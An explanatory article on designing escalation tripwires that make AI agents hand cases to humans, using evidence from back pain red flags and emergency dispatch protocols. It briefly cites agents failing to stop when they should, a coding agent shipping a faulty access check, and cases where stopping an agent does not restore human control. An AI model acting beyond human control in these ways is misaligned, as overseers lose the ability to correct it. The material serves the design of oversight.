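# Designing escalation tripwires for autonomous agents: evidence from medical red flags and emergency dispatch

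## Tripwires, red flags and dispatch protocols: the basic terms

An escalation tripwire is a rule that makes an autonomous agent stop and hand a case to a human when a stated cue is present. The agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as reading messages, looking up records, sending replies and making payments. A cue is anything observable that the rule specifies, such as a mention of chest pain in a patient's message or a payment above a fixed sum. The handover is the transfer of the case, along with the information the human needs to act. Each tripwire has a target event, the outcome it is meant to catch, such as a cardiac arrest or an irreversible wrong payment.

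Medicine has used rules like this since the late 1970s and the 1980s. Clinicians look for red flags during a consultation, and call-takers on emergency lines follow dispatch protocols. Researchers have counted how often these rules catch dangerous cases, miss them, or raise false alarms. Comparable counts for AI agents are few and recent, which is the main reason to look at the medical ones.

Software developers already use "tripwire" in a slightly different sense. In the sample code of OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a tripwire is a check that runs alongside the agent and halts it by raising an error when, for instance, a customer writes that they may cancel a subscription. The developer has to build any handover to a person separately, whereas an escalation tripwire includes the handover by definition.

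### Cues in the case, in the action and in the agent

A cue in the case is a fact about the person or situation the agent is dealing with, such as a symptom or a threat. The agent or a separate monitor has to read and interpret the material to notice it.

A cue in the action concerns what the agent is about to do, which may be irreversible, too expensive, or outside the agent's authority. Under *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and agents, an agent that reaches an "authority boundary" declares an abstention, and a coordinating program logs it and escalates to the right person. Ordinary code can often detect these cues, since a list of the tools that delete files or move money may be enough.

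A cue in the agent is a fact about the agent's own state, such as low confidence in its next step or a third failed attempt at the same step.

Real designs mix these. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

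Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the agent will succeed, and $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ is the lowest acceptable confidence. Actions that nobody can undo make up the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$, and the agent may spend up to $B_{\text{auto}}$ without asking. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so the rule fires whenever any of its parts does. Adding a part never reduces the number of handovers. It may catch more of the cases that need a human, but it may also interrupt more of the cases that don't.

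*A2H* (2026), a protocol for agents to contact humans, has similar triggers: low confidence, irreversible side effects, and a loop or an exhausted step limit. OpenAI's guide names two main ones, repeated failure and high-risk actions. Neither the formula nor these two lists includes a cue in the case as a separate reason to call a human, although medicine has more evidence on this kind of cue than on any other.

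Confidence is a weaker cue than its popularity suggests. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments. All eight models are well behind today's best, so the share of overestimates may be different now, and a designer would have to measure it for the model in use.

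Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request made up 13%, asking for missing credentials or access 12%, and seeking approval before acting 11%. Most of these look like ordinary working questions rather than tripwires in the sense used here. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

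### Red flags and dispatch protocols

A red flag is a symptom, sign or piece of history that suggests a serious condition needing urgent attention, such as a past cancer in someone who now has low back pain. The review *Chronic Low Back Pain* dates the first descriptions of red flags for low back pain to the 1980s. In *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*, Storari, Piai and colleagues (2025) compared fourteen guidelines and guideline reviews and found no standard definition. They proposed defining red flags as specific signs or symptoms, from the patient's history or the physical examination, that raise suspicion of a serious or life-threatening condition and may warrant referral. A red flag in this sense does not establish the diagnosis. It also gives no clear guidance on how soon the referral should happen, which the review considers a real gap. *Prevalence of non-spinal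 pathology and red flag diagnoses* distinguishes red flags from "red flag conditions", the disorders that the flags help clinicians find, which is the same distinction as that between a cue and a target event.

A dispatch protocol is a set of scripted questions and rules that an emergency call-taker uses to decide what help to send and how fast. In the most widespread one, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), the call-taker reads from a script and often has no clinical training. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) describes how calls open in Western Australia. The call-taker asks for the address and phone number, then whether the patient is awake and whether they are breathing. If the patient is unconscious and not breathing, the call-taker can send help for a cardiac arrest before asking anything else. In England, three questions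 come before the script, according to *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*. They are whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake, and whether the breathing is noisy. For other calls, the call-taker picks the main complaint and works through its questions, and the answers produce a code. *Nine golden codes* explains the code 09-E-01, in which 09 stands for cardiac or respiratory arrest, E for the highest of five levels of response, and 01 for "not breathing at all". *'Blue-lighting' seizure-related needs in care homes* gives examples for seizures, where the letter is A if the patient has stopped seizing and is breathing regularly, and D if the fits are continuous or multiple. The final priority is often set locally. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025)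 explains that Quebec converts each code into its own priority, from P0 for an immediate threat to life down to P7 for cases that another service could take.

Escalation rules differ in how much judgement they leave to the person applying them. A red flag list leaves the decision to the clinician, while the MPDS script leaves the call-taker very little discretion. Criteria-based dispatch falls between the two. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) describes it as the other main family of dispatch systems, common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the Swiss canton of Vaud, nurses and paramedics with at least five years in the field choose most of their own questions, and only those about consciousness and breathing are compulsory. Designers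 of agent tripwires face the same choice between a fixed rule that the model cannot override and an instruction that leaves the decision to the model's judgement.

### One clinic's inbox in numbers

Suppose an agent answers 20,000 patient messages a month for a group of clinics, renewing prescriptions, moving appointments and answering questions about test results. In 200 of those messages (1%), the patient needs a clinician the same day, and the clinics have given the agent a tripwire to identify them.

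The figure of 200 must come from a source other than the agent. Clinicians might reread the messages without seeing what the agent did, or the clinics might check what later happened to each patient. This independent judgement or outcome is called the reference standard, and any errors in it affect every measure below.

Suppose the month turns out like this:

| | Needed a clinician the same day | Did not | Total |
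|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handed over | 180 | 1,980 | 2,160 |
| Agent kept the message | 20 | 17,820 | 17,840 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the target event is present, here 200 of 20,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a human that the tripwire flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases not needing a human that it does not flag, here 17,820 of 19,800, which is also 90%.

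Positive predictive value is the share of handovers that needed a human. Here it is 180 of 2,160, or 8.3%, so eleven of every twelve handovers are needless. The value is low even for a tripwire described as "90% accurate" because non-urgent messages outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1, and a tenth of the non-urgent messages is far more than nine tenths of the urgent ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of 14%, which was the share of severe cases among Vaud's ambulance missions, the positive predictive value would be 59%. A clinic group that copies a tripwire from a hospital with sicker patients should therefore expect a larger share of needless handovers, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

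The likelihood ratio separates what the tripwire contributes from what the base rate contributes. It is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds that the target event is present. For a tripwire that fires, it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity:

$$LR_{+} = \frac{0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 9$$

Before the agent reads a message, the odds that it is urgent are 1 to 99. If the tripwire fires, the odds rise to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is one chance in twelve, the 8.3% calculated earlier. If it does not fire, the likelihood ratio is $(1 - 0.90)/0.90$, or one ninth, which lowers the odds to 1 to 891. This corresponds to the 20 urgent messages among the 17,840 that the agent kept. A cue with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it sounds.

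Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the agent sorts correctly, is a poor measure of performance when the target event is rare. The agent in the example is 90% accurate, but an agent with no tripwire, which never hands anything over, would be 99% accurate and miss all 200 patients.

Many tripwires also have an adjustable threshold, the estimated probability of the target event above which the agent hands over. Lowering the threshold moves messages from the bottom row of the table to the top row, so sensitivity rises or stays the same and specificity falls or stays the same. For a cue in the agent, the target event is usually the agent's own mistake, so a rule to escalate when confidence drops below 80% amounts to a threshold of 20%.

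### Two denominators for over-triage

Over-triage means treating a case as more urgent than it is, and under-triage means treating it as less urgent. The example has 1,980 cases of over-triage and 20 of under-triage. Converting these counts into rates causes problems.

Medical papers use "over-triage rate" for two different calculations, both correct. The 1,980 needless handovers are 10% of all 19,800 non-urgent messages, but 91.7% of the 2,160 messages that the agent sent as urgent. Under-triage has the same problem. The 20 missed patients are 10% of the urgent messages, but only 0.11% of the messages that the agent kept.

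In real data, the two denominators can give very different rates. Dami and colleagues report an over-triage rate of 78%, meaning that 78% of lights-and-siren dispatches went to less severe cases. Those dispatches made up 52% of all less severe cases. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* counts 47 under-triaged patients in Sweden and reports the rate both ways, as 11.2% and 28.8%. Nicoletta and colleagues print the formula that divides by all non-urgent cases, but their 74.7% for standard MPDS priorities fits the other denominator. The printed formula would give 67.4%.

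Researchers have reasons for using either denominator. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, from a Norwegian hospital, divides by the number of trauma team activations because the hospital also treats about 3,400 people a year with minor injuries. Few of them would ever be considered for a trauma team, and including them would make over-triage look tiny. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* divides by all patients with minor injuries, which ties the rate directly to specificity. For under-triage, *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* notes the criticism that the conventional method gives figures that are too low where most injuries are minor, as in the extreme case of the clinic's 0.11%.

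The choice of denominator matters to anyone who writes a target into a contract or a safety case. The last of these studies takes a 35% ceiling on over-triage from American trauma guidance. The clinic's tripwire would meet that ceiling with one denominator and far exceed it with the other. Asking for the four counts in the table avoids the problem, since every rate can be calculated from them.

### How far the comparison with medicine goes

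A call-taker's blind spot affects only the calls that person takes. The Western Australian service had 85 call-takers for 110,401 calls in the first half of 2021, about 1,300 each, and their blind spots presumably differed. One agent handles all 20,000 of the clinic's messages with the same model and the same instructions. If it tends to take "my arm feels heavy" for a muscle complaint, it may do so for every patient who writes that, and nearly all of the 20 misses a month could involve the same kind of patient. A sensitivity of 90% would not reveal this pattern. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a software case in which an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the error went out unnoticed in more than 170 apps. Dispatch scripts share some of this weakness, because every call-taker reads the same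 one. Quebec's 2023 change to the priority of 126 codes affected 6,263 of the calls in the study.

An agent that works from messages also cannot see the patient, so it cannot check for the red flags that a clinician finds only on examination. Dispatch is the closer model because call-takers usually cannot see the patient either. But they can hear the caller, and sometimes the patient's breathing, and they can ask the next question immediately. A patient who sends a message at night may not answer a follow-up question until morning.

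Probably the most basic difference is that an agent may itself cause the harm, for example by issuing a wrong refund or deleting a database, whereas a call-taker does not cause the cardiac arrest being reported. The timing of a tripwire therefore matters, but the table does not show it, because a tripwire that fires just after a payment has gone through still counts as a catch. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists failures in which people regain control only after a consequential action has begun, and others in which an attempt to stop the agent does not restore human control. Designers can withhold the agent's power to act until a human approves, a remedy that medicine does not have for a cardiac arrest.

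The comparison holds much better for the conditions of the work. Serious events are rare in both settings. Few people with back pain have a dangerous disease, and only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared to be irreversible. The share that were both irreversible and wrong must be smaller still, so the base-rate arithmetic applies fully to agents. Reports are also incomplete in both settings. Vaud's dispatchers filed 60% of missions under "undefined problem", sometimes because the caller was not near the patient or was too agitated to answer. The CHAP proposal describes a similar case in commerce, in which a customer with two open orders mentions cancelling only one.

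Human time is also scarce in both emergency dispatch and work with autonomous agents. An ambulance sent to a minor complaint is not available for the next cardiac arrest, and the *A2H* protocol minimizes contact with humans to avoid overloading them. The clinic's staff would have to open 2,160 handovers a month to find 180 patients, who would wait while staff read the needless ones.

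## Choosing the cues that trigger a handover

In the clinic example, staff open twelve handovers for every urgent message they find. That ratio depends mostly on which cues set off the tripwire. Low back pain is the best example, because its red flags are probably the most heavily tested in medicine.

Henschke, Maher and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology*, followed 1,172 people for a year after they saw a primary care clinician in Sydney about acute back pain. The clinicians asked each patient 25 red flag questions. Eleven patients (0.9%) turned out to have a serious illness, eight of them a fracture. But 80.4% had at least one red flag, and the median patient had two. Referring everyone with a flag would have sent about 942 people for further tests to find at most 11 who were seriously ill.

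The clinicians, who didn't follow such a rule, diagnosed serious disease in eleven patients at the first visit and were right about five. They raised only six false alarms, but they also missed six of the eleven patients who did have serious disease. A useful set of cues would have to catch more serious cases than the clinicians did without flagging four patients in five.

### What the tests of back pain flags found

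Downie, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture*, collected 14 studies that had checked 53 flags against scans or long follow-up. They worked out how likely the disease is in a patient who has the flag, assuming base rates of 1% for fracture and 0.5% for cancer in primary care, and 5% and 1.5% in hospitals and specialist clinics. A few flags raised the probability a lot:

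| Flag | Target | Probability of disease with the flag (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bruise or graze | Fracture | 62% (49–74%) |
| Prolonged corticosteroid use | Fracture | 33% (10–67%) |
| Severe trauma | Fracture | 11% (8–16%) |
| Older age | Fracture | 9% (3–25%) |
| Past cancer, emergency department | Cancer | 33% (22–46%) |
| Past cancer, primary care | Cancer | 7% (3–16%) |
| Older age, unexplained weight loss, or no improvement after a month | Cancer | below 3% each |

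Most of the other red flags for back pain barely changed the probability of a serious cause. Upper back pain, for example, has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for cancer, yet guidelines list it. A European guideline on chronic back pain has ten red flags, but Downie and colleagues found only past cancer and prolonged steroid use informative.

The high figures need care. The 62% for a bruise or graze comes from emergency patients, with an assumed base rate of 5%. With the same likelihood ratio of about 31, the sign would give 24% in primary care, at a base rate of 1%. Three quarters of the 53 flags had only one study behind them. Plain "corticosteroid use" gave a 4% probability of fracture in one study, against 33% for "prolonged" use in another. The intervals overlap, so some of that gap may be chance, but a designer who drops a cue's qualifier may end up with a much weaker cue.

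Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has since updated its work on fracture in *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* (2023), which covers studies up to July 2022. It includes 14 studies on fracture, compared with Downie and colleagues' eight, but the same four flags performed best. In primary care, the likelihood ratio for age over 70 was 11.2, and estimates ranged from 1.9 to 12.9 for trauma and from 4.0 to 48.5 for steroid use. The interval around the 4.0 estimate ran from 0.2 to 79, so that study does not show whether steroid use raises or lowers the odds of fracture. It is somewhat reassuring that the same flags performed best after more studies were added, but most of the added studies had weaknesses and the reviewers could not pool the results.

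There is less evidence on cancer. The latest version of Cochrane's *Physician use of red flags to screen for cancer* covers studies only up to April 2012, and its six primary care studies found only 21 tumours in 6,622 patients. A history of cancer was the only clearly useful flag. *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) searched up to March 2025 and found mostly case reports and reviews, and a history of cancer was still the most reliable flag.

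Even good flags miss many patients. *Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red* (Premkumar et al., 2018) reviewed 9,940 patients at a specialist spine center and found that 64% of those with spinal cancer had none of the flags associated with it. These patients were much more likely to have a serious disorder than the ones in Sydney; 8% had one, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. Notarangelo and colleagues report that age over 50 wrongly flagged 34% of the Sydney patients without cancer and 67% of those at the spine center. A designer can't assume that a cue's false-positive rate will carry over from one setting to another.

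The origins of the red flags in guidelines may help explain why so many are weak. In *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines*, Verhagen, Downie and colleagues (2017) looked for the origin of each of the 13 cancer flags listed in 16 guidelines. For five, they found no origin and no accuracy data. Several others seem to go back to case reports. Night pain and past cancer may both come from a doctor's 1911 account of three women with spinal tumours.

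Past cancer was a good cue, with a likelihood ratio between 6.4 and 15.3. The evidence for night pain is much weaker, although 12 of the 16 guidelines list it or something close to it. In the one accuracy study that Verhagen and colleagues found, two of the five cancer patients had night pain, compared with 53% of the other patients, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.75. Five patients are far too few to show that night pain makes cancer less likely, but the study doesn't support using it as a cue. A second study, which Notarangelo and colleagues cite, gives a ratio of about 1.1.

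The guidelines also disagree. Downie and colleagues compared eight guidelines that together listed 26 flags for fracture and 27 for cancer, and no two had the same set for either. In the later group of 16 guidelines, seven of the 13 cancer flags appear in only one. Those seven include "strong clinical suspicion", one of only two flags that Verhagen and colleagues judged informative. They were looking for a likelihood ratio of around 15, which would raise a probability of 0.8% to about 10%. Strong suspicion had ratios from 12 to 54, but it is a clinician's overall impression, so it doesn't identify a specific sign to look for. The nearest equivalent in an agent is the model's own estimate that something is wrong.

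### The arithmetic of "any one flag"

Some guidelines have told clinicians to order imaging whenever a single flag is present. Downie and colleagues cite one from Western Australia and call the advice unwise. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tripwire has ten cues, each of which fires on 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others. A harmless case gets through only if none of the ten fires, so the share of harmless cases that the tripwire hands over is

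$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

If a rule fires when any one of ten independent cues is present, and each cue is 95% specific, the rule is only 60% specific. With 25 cues, it would fire on 72% of harmless cases. This effect is enough to explain the Sydney result, since 25 independent questions that each flag 6.3% of patients would together flag 80.4% of them. To keep a ten-cue rule from firing on more than 5% of harmless cases, a designer would need cues that each fire on about 0.5% of them.

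Real cues aren't independent. If all ten always fired on the same cases, the overall rate would stay at 5%, and if they never coincided it would be 50%. Overlap therefore reduces needless handovers, but it usually also means each extra cue adds less sensitivity, because cues that fire together on harmless cases tend to fire together on dangerous ones.

A single common cue can make an "any one" rule hand over too many cases. In the military cohort in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses*, 119,296 of 1,214,604 patients (9.8%) had been in an accident in the 30 days before their first visit for back pain. Doctors diagnosed a vertebral fracture in 2,809 patients (0.2%) within 90 days of that visit. Even if every one of those fractures had followed a recorded accident, only 2.4% of the accident patients would have had one. The patients' mean age was about 35, and the fracture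 rate would be higher in older people. Still, "any recent accident" looks like a much poorer cue than "severe trauma", and it would hand over about a tenth of all patients.

### Combinations and weighted scores

The obvious repair is to require more than one cue. Take the clinic's 20,000 monthly messages again, 200 of them urgent, and ten independent cues that each appear in 30% of urgent messages and 5% of the rest:

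| Rule | Urgent messages caught | Needless handovers | Share of handovers that needed a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one cue | 194 | 7,945 | 2.4% |
| At least two | 170 | 1,706 | 9.1% |
| At least three | 123 | 228 | 35% |

Requiring two cues instead of one misses 24 more urgent messages but avoids more than 6,000 needless handovers. Requiring three instead of two avoids another 1,478 but misses 47 more patients, a tradeoff most clinics would probably refuse.

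Actual combinations do less well than this because the cues overlap. Raison, Alwan and colleagues (2014), in *The Reliability of Red Flags in Spinal Cord Compression*, studied 206 patients admitted with back pain, 32 of whom had compression of the spinal cord or of the nerve roots below it. Numbness in the saddle area had a likelihood ratio of 2.11, and bladder or bowel trouble had one of 2.45. If the two signs were independent, the ratio for having both would be 5.2, the product of the two, but the measured ratio was 3.46. Requiring both signs also cut sensitivity to 27%, from 65% for bladder or bowel trouble alone.

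How a rule combines its cues matters as much as which cues it uses. Notarangelo and colleagues report a likelihood ratio of 10.25 for cancer when a pathas both a past cancer and unexplained weight loss. But only 8.2% of the cancer patients in that study had lost weight, so a rule requiring both cues can't catch more than 8.2% of them. They also cite a set of four flags (age over 50, past cancer, weight loss and no improvement after a month) with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%. This rule must trigger on any one flag, because a rule requiring all four would catch no more patients than its rarest flag does. Its four real flags therefore produce the same 40% false-positive rate as the ten imaginary ones. Notarangelo and colleagues took these figures from other reviews and advise caution with them.

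A weighted score avoids having to choose between "any" and "all". Each cue adds points in proportion to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and the agent hands over when the total is high enough:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \sum_i \log LR_i$$

The sum includes only the cues observed in the case, though a full version would also subtract points for absent cues. A single strong cue can outweigh several weak ones. The formula is exact only if the cues are independent both among dangerous cases and among harmless ones. For the two signs that Raison and colleagues studied, it would overstate the combined ratio by half. Designers can avoid this error by fitting all the weights together on past cases, but that requires many dangerous cases.

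Back pain studies rarely include enough serious cases to test rules that combine warning signs. Henschke and colleagues built a fracture rule from four features: being female, being over 70, severe trauma and prolonged steroid use. With any three present, the probability of fracture was 90%, but the interval ran from 34% to 99% because the whole cohort contained only eight fractures. Downie and colleagues noted that nobody had yet validated such rules on new patients. A rule with high overall accuracy can also miss many of the serious cases. Verhagen and colleagues describe an early rule, combining past cancer with a raised blood marker of inflammation, that classified 97% of patients correctly but missed 6 of the 13 cancers.

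### When the target event is too rare to measure

Some diseases are so rare that researchers can't measure a flag's accuracy. Yusuf, Finucane and Selfe (2019), in *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection*, set out to review the accuracy of infection flags but had to give up. The disease affects 0.2 to 2.4 people per 100,000 a year, which they say makes a forward-looking accuracy study virtually impossible. In the military cohort, 114 patients had a spinal infection, or about one in 10,700. At that rate, a study as large as the Sydney one would include about 0.1 cases on average.

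Yusuf and colleagues could describe only known cases of infection, 2,224 of them from 40 papers. Fever was present in 55%, diabetes in 18%, and intravenous drug use in 9%. Each percentage is a kind of sensitivity, and the figure for fever is useful because a tripwire that relied on fever alone would have missed nearly half of the cases. But a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often uninfected patients have a fever, and papers about infected patients don't include that data.

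False-positive rates can be measured without any target events. In the Sydney cohort, which contained no cancers, nine cancer flags had false-positive rates between 0.1% and 24%. For fever, Verhagen and colleagues list a specificity of 98% from a walk-in clinic. Combined with the 55% sensitivity, this gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 27. This crude estimate is probably too high, since most of the infection papers came from hospitals, where the disease is more advanced. Even so, a ratio of 27 would raise the probability of spinal infection only from one in 10,700 to about one in 390.

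Agent designers are in the same position with their worst outcomes. A company may have no example of its agent deleting the main customer database, but it can count how often a proposed cue fires across thousands of ordinary tasks. To estimate how often the cue would fire when such a deletion is about to happen, it has to borrow from incidents at other companies or from its own near misses, and it should label the estimate as borrowed.

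### The case for weak flags

Clinicians have a reasonable argument for keeping weak flags on their lists, because missing a cancer or a compressed spinal cord is far worse than an unneeded scan. Raison and colleagues found likelihood ratios of only 2.1 to 3.5 but still recommend a low threshold for imaging when the signs are present, because the damage can be severe.

The argument is sound for their patients, 15.5% of whom had compression. Both signs together, with a likelihood ratio of 3.46, would raise that to 39%. In the military cohort, doctors diagnosed cauda equina syndrome (compression of the nerve roots at the base of the spinal cord) in 187 of 1.2 million patients. The same likelihood ratio would raise the probability there to about one in 1,900. So a severe target event justifies acting on a weak cue much more when the base rate is fairly high than when it is tiny.

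Another defence is that a flag doesn't have to lead to a referral. Verhagen and colleagues cite the American College of Physicians, which advises starting treatment and seeing the patient again soon when the suspicion of cancer is weak. Notarangelo and colleagues accept watchful waiting when only low-risk or intermediate-risk flags are present. *Red flag screening for low back pain* (2017) also recommends watchful waiting, but it rejects screening by red flags altogether, partly because the absence of a flag does little to rule out disease. OrthoBuzz's *Some Flags for Low Back Pain Screening Should be Yellow, Not Red* (2018) has the same idea in its title.

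The evidence for follow-up is indirect but fairly persuasive. Verhagen and colleagues describe five case reports of cancer in which the first examination gave no reason to refer, and clinicians ordered tests mainly because the symptoms got worse over the next two to six weeks. In the military cohort, the median time from the first visit to a red flag diagnosis was 22 days. A planned follow-up can catch cases that no cue at the first visit would have caught. However, none of this evidence compares follow-up with immediate referral, and the benefit depends on the follow-up being carried out.

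A weak cue can trigger a smaller step than a handover to a human. The agent might hold the case for a day, ask for a document, or check a second record, and hand over only if that check also looks bad. It has to make this check before it acts. Verhagen and colleagues cite a modelled strategy for cancer testing that works this way. It refers patients who have at least one of four flags and either a strongly raised blood marker or a suspicious X-ray. This strategy had the highest specificity and the lowest cost of those compared, but it still missed two patients with cancer.

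### Building a cue list for a payments agent

Suppose an agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month for a manufacturer, and about 20 of those payments (0.2%) go wrong. The figures in this example are invented.

The designer first defines the target event precisely enough to count it. "Money goes to the wrong recipient or in the wrong amount, and the company fails to recover it within 30 days" is precise enough, whereas "a suspicious payment" is too vague. The definition can greatly change the measured rate. In the military study, the rate of red flag diagnoses fell from 2.9% to 1.5% without urinary infections and gynaecological conditions. A time limit also helps. Storari and colleagues cite a definition of severe disease that separates conditions needing attention within 48 hours from those that can wait up to 30 days, and a cue list for the first group may be wrong for the second.

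The designer next lists candidate cues from past incidents, the accounts staff and other companies' rules. The list can be long at this stage. The designer also records where each cue came from, because a cue based on one memorable fraud has little support, as night pain did in 1911.

Then someone counts. The company takes 100 confirmed wrong payments and a random sample of 2,000 correct ones from the same months, and a member of staff who doesn't know which is which marks the cues in each. Dividing the two shares gives the likelihood ratio:

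| Cue | In 100 wrong payments | In 2,000 correct payments | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the payment is wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account differs from the one on file | 40 | 20 (1%) | 40 | 7.4% | Hand over |
| Same supplier and amount as an invoice already paid | 25 | 30 (1.5%) | 17 | 3.2% | Hand over |
| Amount exceeds the purchase order | 20 | 80 (4%) | 5 | 1.0% | Test in combination |
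| First payment to this supplier | 24 | 120 (6%) | 4 | 0.8% | Test in combination |
| Invoice marked "urgent" | 30 | 500 (25%) | 1.2 | 0.2% | Drop |
| Invoice arrived outside office hours | 18 | 360 (18%) | 1 | 0.2% | Drop |

If the cues were independent, handing over every payment with any of these six cues would stop 46% of the company's correct payments, or about 4,600 a month. "Urgent" and "outside office hours" would cause most of these stops, although neither helps predict whether a payment is wrong.

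The two middling cues are worth testing together. Suppose 6 of the wrong payments and 8 of the correct ones are first payments that also exceed the purchase order. The likelihood ratio for the pair is 15, a little under the 20 expected from multiplying the cues' separate ratios. With counts this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 42. The designer might include the pair provisionally and check it on the next few months' payments, because a combination chosen from one set of data usually performs better on that data than on later data. Either cue alone can trigger a less disruptive step, such as a query to the buyer who placed the order.

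The resulting tripwire hands over a payment when it shows either of two single cues or both cues in one pair. If no payment meets more than one of these three conditions, the tripwire catches 71% of wrong payments, about 14 a month, and needlessly hands over about 290 correct ones. That is about twenty needless handovers for each wrong payment caught. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much a missed wrong payment costs compared with a review.

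That leaves 29% of wrong payments with no useful warning sign. For these, some cues can justify a handover by severity alone, because a likelihood ratio doesn't measure how much damage a wrong payment would do. A transfer of \$200,000 may be no more error-prone than one of \$200, but at an error rate of 0.2%, the expected loss is \$400 for the large transfer and 40 cents for the small one if the money can't be recovered. So the company doesn't need a study of past errors to have a person check the large one.

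Three cues qualify for this agent: an irreversible payment above a set sum; any action outside the authority the company gave the agent, such as agreeing to new credit terms; and any change that would weaken a later check, such as editing the bank account on file. That edit moves no money, but it deserves a handover because it would disable the best predictive cue in the table.

Irreversibility may be a narrow enough cue to use alone for a general-purpose agent, because few of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. But most bank transfers are hard to reverse, so a payments agent using that cue alone would hand over nearly all of its work. Its cue must also depend on the amount transferred.

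Back pain has no real equivalent of these cues. Its severity depends on a disease that the clinician can't yet see and that any patient might have, so the clinician can't use severity to tell patients apart. A payments agent, by contrast, has the amount and the recipient before it acts.

Low confidence, an unusual hour and a new supplier don't get this exemption. Using any of them as a cue assumes that errors are more likely when it is present, and the designer has to support that assumption with counts. A severity cue also needs one count of how often it will fire, which the company can get from last year's ledger before the agent makes its first payment.

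## Turning cues into questions: what dispatch protocols show

The payments agent can check its best cue with a line of code because it has both account numbers. Few cues in the clinic's inbox are that easy to check. A designer has to turn "possible heart attack" into a question that a worried patient can answer, or that a model can answer from the patient's message, and then decide what should happen after each answer. Emergency services have worked on this problem for decades and have developed two quite different solutions.

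### One call under two protocols

A 58-year-old man has chest pain, and his wife calls for an ambulance. Under the MPDS, the call-taker establishes that he is awake and breathing, opens the chest pain protocol (number 10) and reads out its questions. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the answers become a code. Because he is at least 35, the code is 10-C-3 if he is breathing normally and has no other symptoms, and the standard response is one advanced ambulance without lights and sirens. The code rises to level D, and the ambulance uses lights and sirens, if his wife reports any one of the following: he is clammy, changing colour, not alert or struggling to speak between breaths, or he has had a heart attack before. The call-taker can apply this rule without knowing why a sign such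 as clammy skin matters.

In most of Sweden, the wife would reach a call-taker who uses the Medical Index, a criteria-based protocol. It has 30 chapters, each of which covers one kind of complaint and lists medical conditions under three priority levels (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017, *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*). The call-taker opens the chapter that fits, asks whatever seems useful, decides which listed condition the man probably has, and gives the call that condition's priority. His clammy skin affects the priority only if the call-taker learns of it, by asking or because his wife mentions it, and connects it with his heart. Experience presumably helps. In *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*, Danish nurses and paramedics describe picturing the patient from cases they saw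 in emergency departments and ambulances.

An agent can use either a scripted or a criteria-based design. In a scripted design, the model only extracts answers from the message (for example, "yes", "no" or "not stated" for clammy skin), and ordinary code turns them into an urgency level. In a criteria-based design, the model reads a list of serious conditions and decides whether the message fits one. The scripted version is easier to audit because a reviewer can check each answer against the message, but it can't detect anything the designer didn't think to ask about.

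### Two questions for a cardiac arrest

The tripwire for cardiac arrest consists of two questions: is the patient conscious, and is the patient breathing normally? Under the American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures*, a "no" to either question should immediately trigger the highest-priority response. Bohm and Kurland note that recognising a cardiac arrest requires both unconsciousness and abnormal or absent breathing. The call-taker then coaches the caller through chest compressions.

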